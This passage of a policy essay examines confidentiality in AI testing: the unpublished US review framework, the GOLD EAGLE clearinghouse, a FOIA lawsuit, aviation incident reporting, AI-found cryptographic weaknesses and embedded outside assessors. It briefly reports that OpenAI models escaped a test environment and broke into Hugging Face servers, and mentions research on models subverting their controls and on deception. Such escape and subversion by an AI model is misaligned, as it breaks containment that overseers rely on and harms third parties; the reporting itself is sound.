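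The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars and publish the data. The comparison works better for released models, because the government can buy a car from a dealer but can't buy an unreleased model. Once an American model is on sale, CAISI could test the public version, as it does with Chinese models, and publish the scores without using anything the developer shared in confidence.

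That would help customers but wouldn't show whether developers act on confidential reports. To show this, the centre could publish yearly figures for each company: how many serious faults the centre reported, how many the company fixed, how long the fixes took and how many passed a retest. OpenAI has already disclosed some of this about its own work, including the one-day fix and the dozen or more British reports. Attackers would learn very little from such figures, and a company that left serious faults unrepaired would have to explain why.

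## The unpublished US framework for covered frontier models

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 invites AI developers to give the US government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Officials finished a framework for this access by the start of August, showed it to a few large companies and refused to publish it. The non-profit Protect Democracy has gone to court to get the text.

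The framework is separate from the agreements that developers signed with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which are also unpublished.

### What the order asks of developers

Only Section 3 of the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* deals with testing. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up the scheme. The last of these helps to defend civilian government networks and essential services.

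Their first task was to develop a classified benchmarking process. It assesses a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets the threshold above which the model becomes a "covered frontier model". Even a model with dangerous knowledge of biology would presumably stay below the threshold if it were poor at hacking.

The NSA's director decides whether a model meets the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency, when a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology could have made it. The NSA probably knows more about breaking into networks than any civilian agency, but its intelligence work could conflict with a developer's interests, as it could in the testing centre's taskforce.

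A reasonable argument for keeping the benchmark secret is that a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. But Tech Policy Press criticised the secrecy, and it prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA holds different companies' models to the same standard. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so even the company that built a model has no firm right to see its score.

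The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government can choose those trusted partners together. They are organisations that get the model early, partly to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure such as power and water supplies.

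Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and public release comes later, though news reports often describe the period as a wait before public release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes this middle stage as a narrower release in place of an immediate public one. The order doesn't limit how long the stage can last. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a draft from May would have asked developers to share models at least 90 days before public release. The final order's period is shorter, but models won't necessarily reach the public any sooner.

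Section 3 also doesn't specify what officials should do with a model once they have it. It lists no tests beyond the benchmark. It doesn't require officials to tell the developer about the weaknesses they find, the developer to fix them, or anyone to write a report at the end. The unpublished framework may cover all of this.

### What a developer gets in return

The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves all of them to be worked out later. A rule on insider risk might stop an official from copying the model, and a rule on use might stop the NSA from using it in its own operations. A developer would want to read these rules before handing over a model worth billions of dollars.

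Under Section 5, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. If an official leaked a model's details, the developer would have to rely on a separate agreement or existing law. The order also contains no safe harbour protecting a company from government action over something the government found during the 30 days.

The order states that nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, so a company can release a model without asking permission. Breaking Defense (2026) describes the NSA's benchmarking as the one part of the scheme that developers cannot opt out of. That is true of models already on sale, which the NSA can test without anyone's consent. But the order gives the agency no way to obtain an unreleased model from a developer that refuses to supply it.

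The ban on licensing applies only to Section 3, so it doesn't stop the government from using other laws. The clearest example came ten days after the order. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit, says that on 12 June the Commerce Department's export control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive. Anthropic responded by suspending access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The government had never used this export power to control access to an AI model before. Mythos 5 became available again first to a group of unnamed trusted partners, and the bureau lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Also in June, OpenAI limited its new models to partners that the government had vetted.

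The bureau didn't act under Executive Order 14409, so the episode doesn't show that officials would punish a company for declining a review. But any developer deciding whether to volunteer will remember it. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". I think the scheme is legally voluntary but a large developer would find it hard to refuse.

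### GOLD EAGLE and the spread of software fixes

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury runs it with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency, and AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily. The White House announced it under the name GOLD EAGLE on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline for setting it up.

Suppose AI models at two companies find the same flaw in a program that hospitals use to store X-rays. Without coordination, the program's maker might receive two reports in different formats, along with hundreds of false alarms. The clearinghouse is meant to keep the companies' scans from interfering with each other, confirm that the flaw is real and decide how urgent it is. It then coordinates the repair and helps distribute the patch. Security researchers use the term coordinated disclosure for the general practice of telling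 those who can fix a flaw about it before telling the public.

GOLD EAGLE therefore deals with faults that AI finds in ordinary software, while the framework, which The Next Web calls the "companion piece", deals with the AI models themselves. The order would not require the clearinghouse to tell other developers if a government tester found that a model could be tricked into helping a criminal.

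For software flaws, though, the design avoids a problem that affects most of the other schemes, because a hospital that installs a shared patch is protected even if it never learns which company found the flaw or how. The order also directs the cybersecurity agency to make defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which seldom have many security experts.

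It is hard to say how well this works in practice. At the launch, the White House said GOLD EAGLE was already taking in and prioritising vulnerabilities from many industries, but it didn't identify the companies involved or the terms on which they had joined. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief in the lawsuit, cites August reporting that raised questions about the Treasury's oversight of the clearinghouse and the funding of its central technology.

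Companies that share information through GOLD EAGLE appear to depend on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields them from some legal liability for sharing information about cyber threats and limits disclosure of what they give the government. A company can therefore report a weakness with less worry that a customer will use the report in a lawsuit. These protections are closer to a safe harbour than anything the financial regulators in London or Hong Kong offer.

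However, the protection lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress then renewed it twice for short periods, the second time until 30 September 2026. At GOLD EAGLE's launch, a senior official said that without another renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". In August the Senate passed a stopgap budget that would extend the Act to 11 December, and Protect Democracy expected the House to agree in early September. The House's defence bill included a ten-year extension, but the Senate's did not. The Act also doesn't mention AI, so it is unclear how far it covers information that AI tools find and exchange.

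### What is known about the framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. The official acknowledged that unclassified documents existed but didn't intend to "broadcast them to everyone".

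White House staff went through the framework with industry the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among those companies. Forlini (2026) calls the document at that meeting the "current draft", so it may have been less finished than the official had suggested.

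Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people whom the White House briefed, as reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and summarised in Protect Democracy's brief:

| Subject | In the executive order | Reported content of the framework | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | What counts as state of the art, or as a risk |
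| Length of review | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | 30 days | Whether officials can ask for more time |
| Security | "Appropriate" protections | High-security storage, limited staff access, detailed logs | What happens after a breach |
| Reviewers | The NSA's director decides which models are covered | Officials from several parts of the administration | Who runs which tests |
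| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded, with no restrictions after release | Whether this will change |

The reported definition is broader than the one in the order, since a national security risk could include help with biological weapons. It is also vaguer, because a phrase such as "state of the art" gives officials more discretion over which companies to approach. The NSA's threshold is secret, but it is presumably a number that officials can apply to every model in the same way.

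The limit on staff access could apply to the developer's employees or to the government's. Protect Democracy reads it as applying to the developer's. In that case, engineers might have to leave the model alone for a month while officials examine it, and couldn't fix faults as testers found them. OpenAI and Anthropic got much of the benefit of working with government testers from making fixes during testing. If the limit applies to government employees, it protects the developer's secrets without burdening the developer. Anyone with the framework's text could probably tell which reading is correct.

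The framework excludes open-weight models. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that it was never going to be the right tool for China's Kimi K3 or Qwen. Chinese developers have little reason to seek US approval. But an American company might be willing to submit an open model early, and the 30 days would be especially useful in that case because nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

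Early reviews seem to have begun before the framework existed. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it that month. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the reported halt to the testing centre's public reports was to last while officials put the order into effect.

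People who disagree on most other AI questions criticized the decision to withhold the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling". Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that the benchmark might need to be classified but told The Daily Signal that "there is no good reason to hide how the program works." Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies the White House hadn't briefed might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

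A Semafor columnist suspected that there wasn't much to hide yet, because the government was still working out how to evaluate these models. The framework turned out to be seven pages long, which fits that view. Officials had told companies they would hold a public event in August to promote the framework, but CBS News reported on 10 September that they still hadn't released it.

### The lawsuit

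Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) went to four agencies on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to government records unless an exemption applies. The agencies were the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Protect Democracy asked for the text of the framework, GOLD EAGLE's terms, the names of the companies taking part in each, and the legal authority for both, but not for the classified benchmark.

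The National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to find and review the records. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to speed up the process. Its draft order for the judge would require the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and hand over the records, with a list of anything they withheld, by the end of the month (Protect Democracy, 2026).

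The first release came quickly. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes 132 pages from the science office, nearly all of them redacted. They revealed little except that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides then narrowed Protect Democracy's request, in a joint report to the court on 15 September, to the framework, the terms AI companies had received for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents naming trusted partners and the records on legal authority.

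The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and was withholding every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the letter and the accompanying index, which Protect Democracy has posted. Reed's *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (2026) gives the same totals. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that officials refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. That agreement probably covered what they would search for and by when, in which case claiming exemptions didn't break it.

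An index of this kind, known as a Vaughn index, has to describe each withheld record well enough for a judge to assess the reason for withholding it:

| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI labs which trusted partners could have a model early | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

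The index is one of the more informative documents about how the scheme works. The emails show that officials were clearing trusted partners five weeks before they finished the framework, and continued to do so afterwards. They also show roughly how selection works, with a developer giving the National Cyber Director's office a confidential list of its customers and the government telling the developer which of them may have the model before the public does.

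The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The four agencies may have no such document, or another agency may hold it. Its only record on the legal authority for either programme is a draft of the order, written nine days before the president signed the final version. Lawyers may have since written a fuller explanation that the four agencies didn't list.

### Do the exemptions fit?

Each exemption has a different purpose, and they fit these records unevenly.

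Exemption 1 protects information that the government has properly classified for national security. In the letter, the government argues that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage". Yet the order requires classification only for the benchmark, and the official who spoke to reporters in August implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been imprecise, or the document may include a few details of the benchmark. If it does, the government could black out those details and release the rest, but it maintains that no part can be separated for release.

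Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which also protects companies in GOLD EAGLE. According to a summary table from the Department of Justice, the relevant provision covers a "cyber threat indicator or defensive measure" shared with the federal government. An indicator is, roughly, information that identifies an attack or a security weakness, such as the address of a server that hackers are using. A defensive measure detects or blocks an attack.

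A framework that officials wrote for developers doesn't seem to fit this description, because the government produced it and didn't receive it from anyone. A list of customers isn't obviously a threat indicator either. The government might argue that giving a bank early access to a model is a defensive measure and that the customers' names describe it, but that would stretch the law a long way. The Department of Justice's table lists only eight uses of the provision, all by the department, so courts have probably had few chances to decide what it covers.

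Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information, is the government's strongest basis for withholding records. A developer's customer list is valuable to its competitors, and companies would be less willing to supply such lists if anyone could request them. This argument applies to the 46 pages about trusted partners but not to the framework, and the government doesn't claim otherwise.

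Exemption 5 covers internal government communications, including legal advice and discussions before a decision. A draft executive order is a standard example. The exemption is harder to apply to the framework because officials announced that it was complete and then showed it to outside companies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, argued that the agencies involved can't claim executive privilege, which protects the president's confidential communications.

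By early December no court appeared to have ruled on any of these claims.

### Security, customers and control over releases

Some of the government's concerns are stronger than its legal arguments. The framework may describe where officials keep unreleased models and who can access them, which would be useful to anyone trying to steal one. The names of trusted partners could also help an attacker, because these organisations have a powerful hacking tool before most defenders have prepared for it, and some may be easier to break into than the developer. Officials have also defended the secrecy on the grounds that the document is still changing, but this argument is weaker, since a government can publish each revision.

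None of this explains why the public can't know how long a review lasts, which agency runs it or what a company should do if it disagrees with the result. Protect Democracy focuses on these questions, arguing that Congress can't supervise a programme whose terms it hasn't seen and that courts can't review decisions they can't identify. Companies that the government leaves off the trusted-partner list can't find out why. If officials favoured a political ally's firm over a rival, nobody outside the process could detect it.

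Protect Democracy considers this danger real because of the administration's record. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) accuses the administration of using regulatory power to set companies against one another and of retaliating against AI companies that restricted how their technology could be used. The lawsuit has produced no evidence that officials chose trusted partners for political reasons, but such evidence was unlikely to emerge because the emails naming the partners are among the records withheld.

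The complaint overstates the government's formal power when it describes officials as "deciding which models may be released". The order gives them no such authority, and the June directive rested on export law. But control over early access is valuable even when the public release follows soon after. A security company that gets a model a month before its competitors can find flaws in its own products and theirs before those competitors can. Smaller AI developers have a similar worry. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that a confidential framework puts small and open-source labs at a disadvantage.

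The secrecy also affects research. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident. The evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 records of what the agents did. Protect Democracy contrasts these publications with the government's silence. Independent testers now know how the escape happened, but they can't find out whether the official review checks for anything like it. They may therefore repeat the government's work, or skip a test because they wrongly assume the review covers it.

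The comparison is limited because OpenAI chose what to release and was describing a past event, while the framework applies to models that companies are still preparing to launch. But the report on a real attack must have been at least as sensitive as a description of a review procedure.

The secrecy also affected state legislators and investors. A California state senator gave the court a statement supporting the lawsuit while the state's legislature was working on AI standards that it couldn't compare with the federal ones. Two of the leading developers were reportedly preparing to go public, and investors couldn't judge whether a government review might delay a product. Protect Democracy warned that the records would lose their value within weeks as new models came out. When the government refused on 30 October to release them, it had already kept them secret for nearly three months.

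### The September Accord and outside auditors

On 29 September, while the lawsuit was under way, the administration added another set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

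Under the framework, officials examine a model for a month before release, while an auditor under the Accord can look at how a company behaves all year, for example whether it follows its own rules when a launch is running late. AI Now listed Microsoft among the companies that knew the framework's details, but Microsoft isn't one of the six.

Companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first contracts may not specify what the auditors should check against. Until someone defines what a competent auditor does, a company could also choose a lenient one. Singapore dealt with a similar problem by publishing its testing guidance before accrediting testers.

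### What must become public

The executive order is public, but it requires almost nothing else about the framework to be made public. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with the company's own highest rating for cyber capabilities. Under the order, nobody has to reveal whether the NSA's director designated it a covered frontier model, whether the government had it for 30 days, what officials found or which organisations got it early. OpenAI may volunteer some of this, unless the unpublished nondisclosure terms prevent it. For most readers, the UK institute's public account of its own tests on the model is still a better source than anything the US framework has produced.

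GOLD EAGLE is a partial exception, since a patch has to reach the software's users. The Accord is voluntary, so a company could keep its auditor's findings to itself without breaking any law.

The remaining option is the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. This is close to the coalition's request for the standards, requirements and structure of the review, with the sensitive details removed. The judge can settle much of the dispute by reading the seven pages in private and deciding which, if any, the public may see.

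## What confidentiality protects and what it costs

Companies and governments often have a good reason to withhold one passage of a document about testing, but end up withholding the whole document for that reason. The unpublished US framework is probably an example.

### Four reasons to keep something secret

| Reason | Information it covers | How long the reason lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Training methods, source code, computing budgets, customer lists | Until competitors catch up |
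| Dangerous knowledge | Ways past a safeguard, unrepaired flaws, steps towards a weapon | Until a fix reaches the people at risk, or indefinitely if there is no fix |
| Candour | Who admitted what, unfinished analysis, near misses | Permanently for the person's name, hardly at all for the lesson |
| Legal exposure | Evidence that a company broke a rule or harmed someone | Until the time limit for a fine or lawsuit has passed |

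Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. A competitor could use either to save months of work, but an error rate would not help it do that. Publishing an error rate might reduce the company's sales, but only because customers would find it useful.

Protecting dangerous knowledge is the strongest of the four reasons for confidentiality, and such knowledge is usually the easiest material to separate from the rest of a report. The exact prompt that gets a model to help with an attack should stay private while it still works. A public report can usually include the kind of weakness, how often testers succeeded and whether the developer has fixed it. Biology is harder because the human body's vulnerabilities can't be patched like software.

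One argument for confidentiality is that people speak more freely when nobody will quote them. The aim is to protect the speaker, so removing their name and any identifying details is enough.

Legal exposure is the weakest reason for confidentiality. A company's wish to avoid a fine isn't a public interest in itself, and an injured patient may need the evidence the company wants to hide. Keeping that evidence secret makes sense only if companies would not otherwise disclose the faults.

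Companies tend to ask for all four protections at once. The Datasphere Initiative's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Business Participation Checklist* advises a firm to get written assurances about its data, findings and intellectual property, and to settle early whether public reports will name it. This is sensible advice for the firm, but in the typical process the initiative describes, the firm signs a nondisclosure agreement before its first meeting with the regulator about what to test. The two sides therefore agree on secrecy before either knows what information it will cover, and the exit report then stays private by default.

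### Who pays for the secrecy

Confidentiality most directly harms whoever makes the same mistake next. A hospital that never hears about another hospital's outdated guidelines may leave its own outdated guidelines in the search index, putting its patients at risk.

The public record also becomes too favourable when companies publish good results more often than bad ones. Suppose 100 products are tested and 20 do badly. If companies publish four-fifths of the good results and one-fifth of the bad ones, readers see 64 good results and four bad ones. The failure rate appears to be about 6 per cent instead of 20, even though no company has published anything false.

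Wording can have a similar effect on a single result. In August 2026, Anthropic's public report described a large speed-up in its research from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under twofold. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public sentence summarized the central estimate fairly, but left out how close it was to a doubling and how unsure the company was. A reader worried about AI speeding up its own development would have wanted to know both.

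Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the tester. A test can produce no successful attacks because the product is secure or because the test is weak. Readers could discount the UK institute's Zero Energy result a little because the institute disclosed that a setup error had given the models a head start. If it had published only the score, outsiders could not have made that adjustment.

Confidentiality also makes favouritism hard to detect. Someone has to see both cases to notice that officials treated two companies differently, and in the records lawsuit the US government is withholding the emails about trusted partners. The government could make favouritism easier to detect without naming anyone by publishing the number of organisations that developers proposed, the number that officials refused, and the grounds for refusal.

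### An invented example with ten firms

Firms may keep quiet about faults even when the group would gain from openness, because disclosure can hurt the firm that makes it. In this invented example, ten firms use similar chatbots, and one discovers a serious fault in its own. If it told the others, it would lose 3 units, and each of the other nine would save 1 unit by avoiding the fault. The group would gain 9 − 3 = 6 units overall, but the firm stays silent because it would be worse off.

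Suppose that 1 of its 3 units is lost custom and the other 2 are the risk of a fine. Three changes to the rules affect its choice in different ways:

| Rule | Cost of disclosing | What the firm gets back | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | 3 | 0 | Silence |
| Name removed | 2 | 0 | Silence |
| Safe harbour | 1 | 0 | Silence |
| Name removed and safe harbour | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |
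| Must disclose to join, nine others in | 3 | 9 | Disclosure |

Removing a firm's name from what it shares keeps it from losing customers, but the regulator still knows which firm it is and can fine it. A safe harbour prevents the fine but not the loss of customers. Neither protection is enough alone, but together they remove the firm's reason to stay silent. Any small benefit, such as the regulator's goodwill, would then be enough to make disclosure worthwhile.

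The condition of entry works differently, because only firms that disclose their own faults may read about the others'. Suppose that every firm has found one fault, each as useful to the others as the first. A member loses 3 by disclosing its fault and saves 1 for each other member. It has a net gain of 6 with nine other members but breaks even with three, so joining is worthwhile only if there are at least four others. A scheme like this could therefore fail because it started too small, and removing names or offering a safe harbour in the early years would help it grow.

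Someone must also enforce the condition, since a firm could join and report only a trivial fault. A tester who has seen the results can prevent this, but organisers can't if the scheme keeps the results from them. Singapore's fixed format, for instance, requires participants to describe their test design but has no field for the faults.

The example leaves out customers' interests. Removing the firm's name saves it 1 unit in lost business, but some of those customers would have been right to leave. Anonymity helps other firms learn about the problem, but it also keeps the firm's own customers from finding out.

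### What pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same thing on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. It soon concluded that pilots would trust the programme more if another organisation received the reports, since the FAA could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no such power, began receiving the reports in 1976. NASA still runs the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the FAA still pays for it.

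A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may phone for more details. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped to show when it arrived, and keeps no copy. It also removes details such as the date, time and airline, or makes them less specific. The system does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards reports about them to the authorities with the names attached.

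The returned slip is valuable because it can spare the reporter a penalty. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it but will not impose a fine or suspend a licence, provided that:

- the reporter sent the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence;
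- the FAA has not found the reporter in violation during the previous five years.

FAA rules also bar the agency from using the report itself as evidence, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. The protection covers only honest mistakes by people with a clean recent record, and it doesn't stop a passenger from suing.

NASA publishes many of the cleaned reports in a searchable database and discusses some of them in a monthly newsletter. When a report describes a hazard that needs prompt attention, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts the airport, manufacturer or FAA office that can fix it.

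NASA has received more than two million reports, which is very good evidence that people use the system, and it maintains that it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The evidence that the system saves lives is weaker. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but better engines, navigation, collision warnings and training arrived in the same decades, and there is no comparable country-sized group that went without reporting. Researchers also can't use the reports to measure how common a mistake is, because a pilot who expects trouble with the FAA has more reason to file than one whose mistake nobody saw. The system supports a specific version of the candour argument, which is that people will report mistakes in large numbers to someone who can't punish them if reporting also protects them from punishment by others.

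Confidential reporting is harder to arrange in AI than in aviation. A pilot is hard to identify among hundreds of thousands of others, but Hong Kong's first sandbox had only ten banks, and only a handful of companies train frontier models. Removing a developer's name from an account of its newest model would not hide its identity from others in the industry. A company also has shareholders, competitors and possibly thousands of injured customers, so a promise to spare it a fine may matter little compared with the lawsuits it could face. Pilots have a further motive to care about safety because their own lives are at risk.

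Reports of AI safeguard failures can also be more useful to attackers than reports of aviation errors. A description of how a model's safeguard failed may be all an attacker needs, whereas a hijacker would gain little from reading that a pilot misread a chart.

In aviation, confidential reporting covers the errors that come before an accident. Accidents themselves go to a federal board, which investigates them and publishes its findings even if the airline objects. The comparison with aviation is therefore most misleading when people use it to argue for voluntary reporting alone. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), a set of proposals from 8 December, divides reporting in a similar way. Companies would have to report defined critical incidents, while vulnerabilities, near misses and warning signs would go through a protected channel.

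### Weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public.

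The companies promptly told the US government about their discoveries and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) made the first announcement on 2 December, saying that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. The NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say that these methods rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

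Full publication could do real harm in this case. Unlike a flaw in one program, a flaw in a widely used mathematical method can't be fixed with one patch, because every bank, hospital and ministry has to find where it uses the method and replace it. Anyone who has stored intercepted messages could also read them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to move their own systems and are now trying to finish in the first half of 2027, but a rural hospital will probably need longer.

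The two companies have therefore restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They aren't publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery, because those details could help a rival work out how hard the weaknesses are to find. They are also adding safeguards so that their models won't help others develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

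Anthropic doesn't treat all such work this way. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which it published in July, describes two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme. The other was against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The reduced version scrambles the data fewer times than the real one. Neither attack affected any system in use, so cryptographers could study them without putting anyone's data at risk. A good test of when to publish seems to be whether people currently depend on the broken method.

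The dispute is about whether the research itself should slow down. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA wanted further work limited to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause and cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography.

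Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that a dangerous discovery may need to stay private while people assess it and prepare a remedy, but she distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing discovery. People trust a cryptographic method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. If those attempts stop, the method becomes less trustworthy without becoming safer. No one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories, and a pause would restrict only the researchers who report what they find.

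Goldwasser has a commercial interest in more cryptography because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products and is named in the article, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest. A defender of a pause could reply that if only two or three companies have models good enough to find these flaws, stopping those companies would gain some time. That may be true for a few months, but nobody outside those companies knows how far behind the others are.

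Her reasoning also counts against keeping the findings secret for long. She credits open review with making cryptography strong, and that review can't happen while the methods are secret. Outsiders must trust that the threat isn't immediate, and a hospital that doesn't know exactly which methods are affected can't decide which systems to replace first. A small group of independent cryptographers could check the work under a confidentiality agreement, and the companies could set a date for publishing it, but the December statement includes neither arrangement.

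### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 both companies began letting outside assessors work on their premises. The assessors see confidential material and then publish their views on it. The value of those views to readers depends heavily on who can cut the published text.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people with company equipment and desks. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can require redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

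In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid publishing information that might speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to tell readers whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

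That is much better than cutting material without saying so. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Another expert might interpret it differently, but the redactions prevent anyone else from seeing it. METR also found it hard to describe some of the cuts without revealing what was in them.

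On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for redactions and publication delays. A delay can be reasonable while the company repairs a weakness, but a report held back for two months could describe a model that most users have already stopped using. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after the UK institute published its unwelcome finding about GPT-6 Astra.

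The terms differ between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by six people on whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks of work from early December on whether OpenAI's own tests catch problems such as deception.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
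|---|---|---|---|
| What the company may remove | In the October assessment, any non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limit | None announced | Staff conversations need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
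| What the assessor may disclose about the limits | Whether there were redactions and whether findings depended on them | How redactions or a refused confirmation affected its conclusions | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and what access OpenAI refused |

Apollo's ban on removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable is a good rule, though a company could often describe an embarrassing passage as confidential too. The rule on staff conversations protects candour, but it gives an engineer's employer more control over the engineer's remarks than the engineer has. Apollo can publish a remark only if the company confirms it or Apollo can prove it by other means. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

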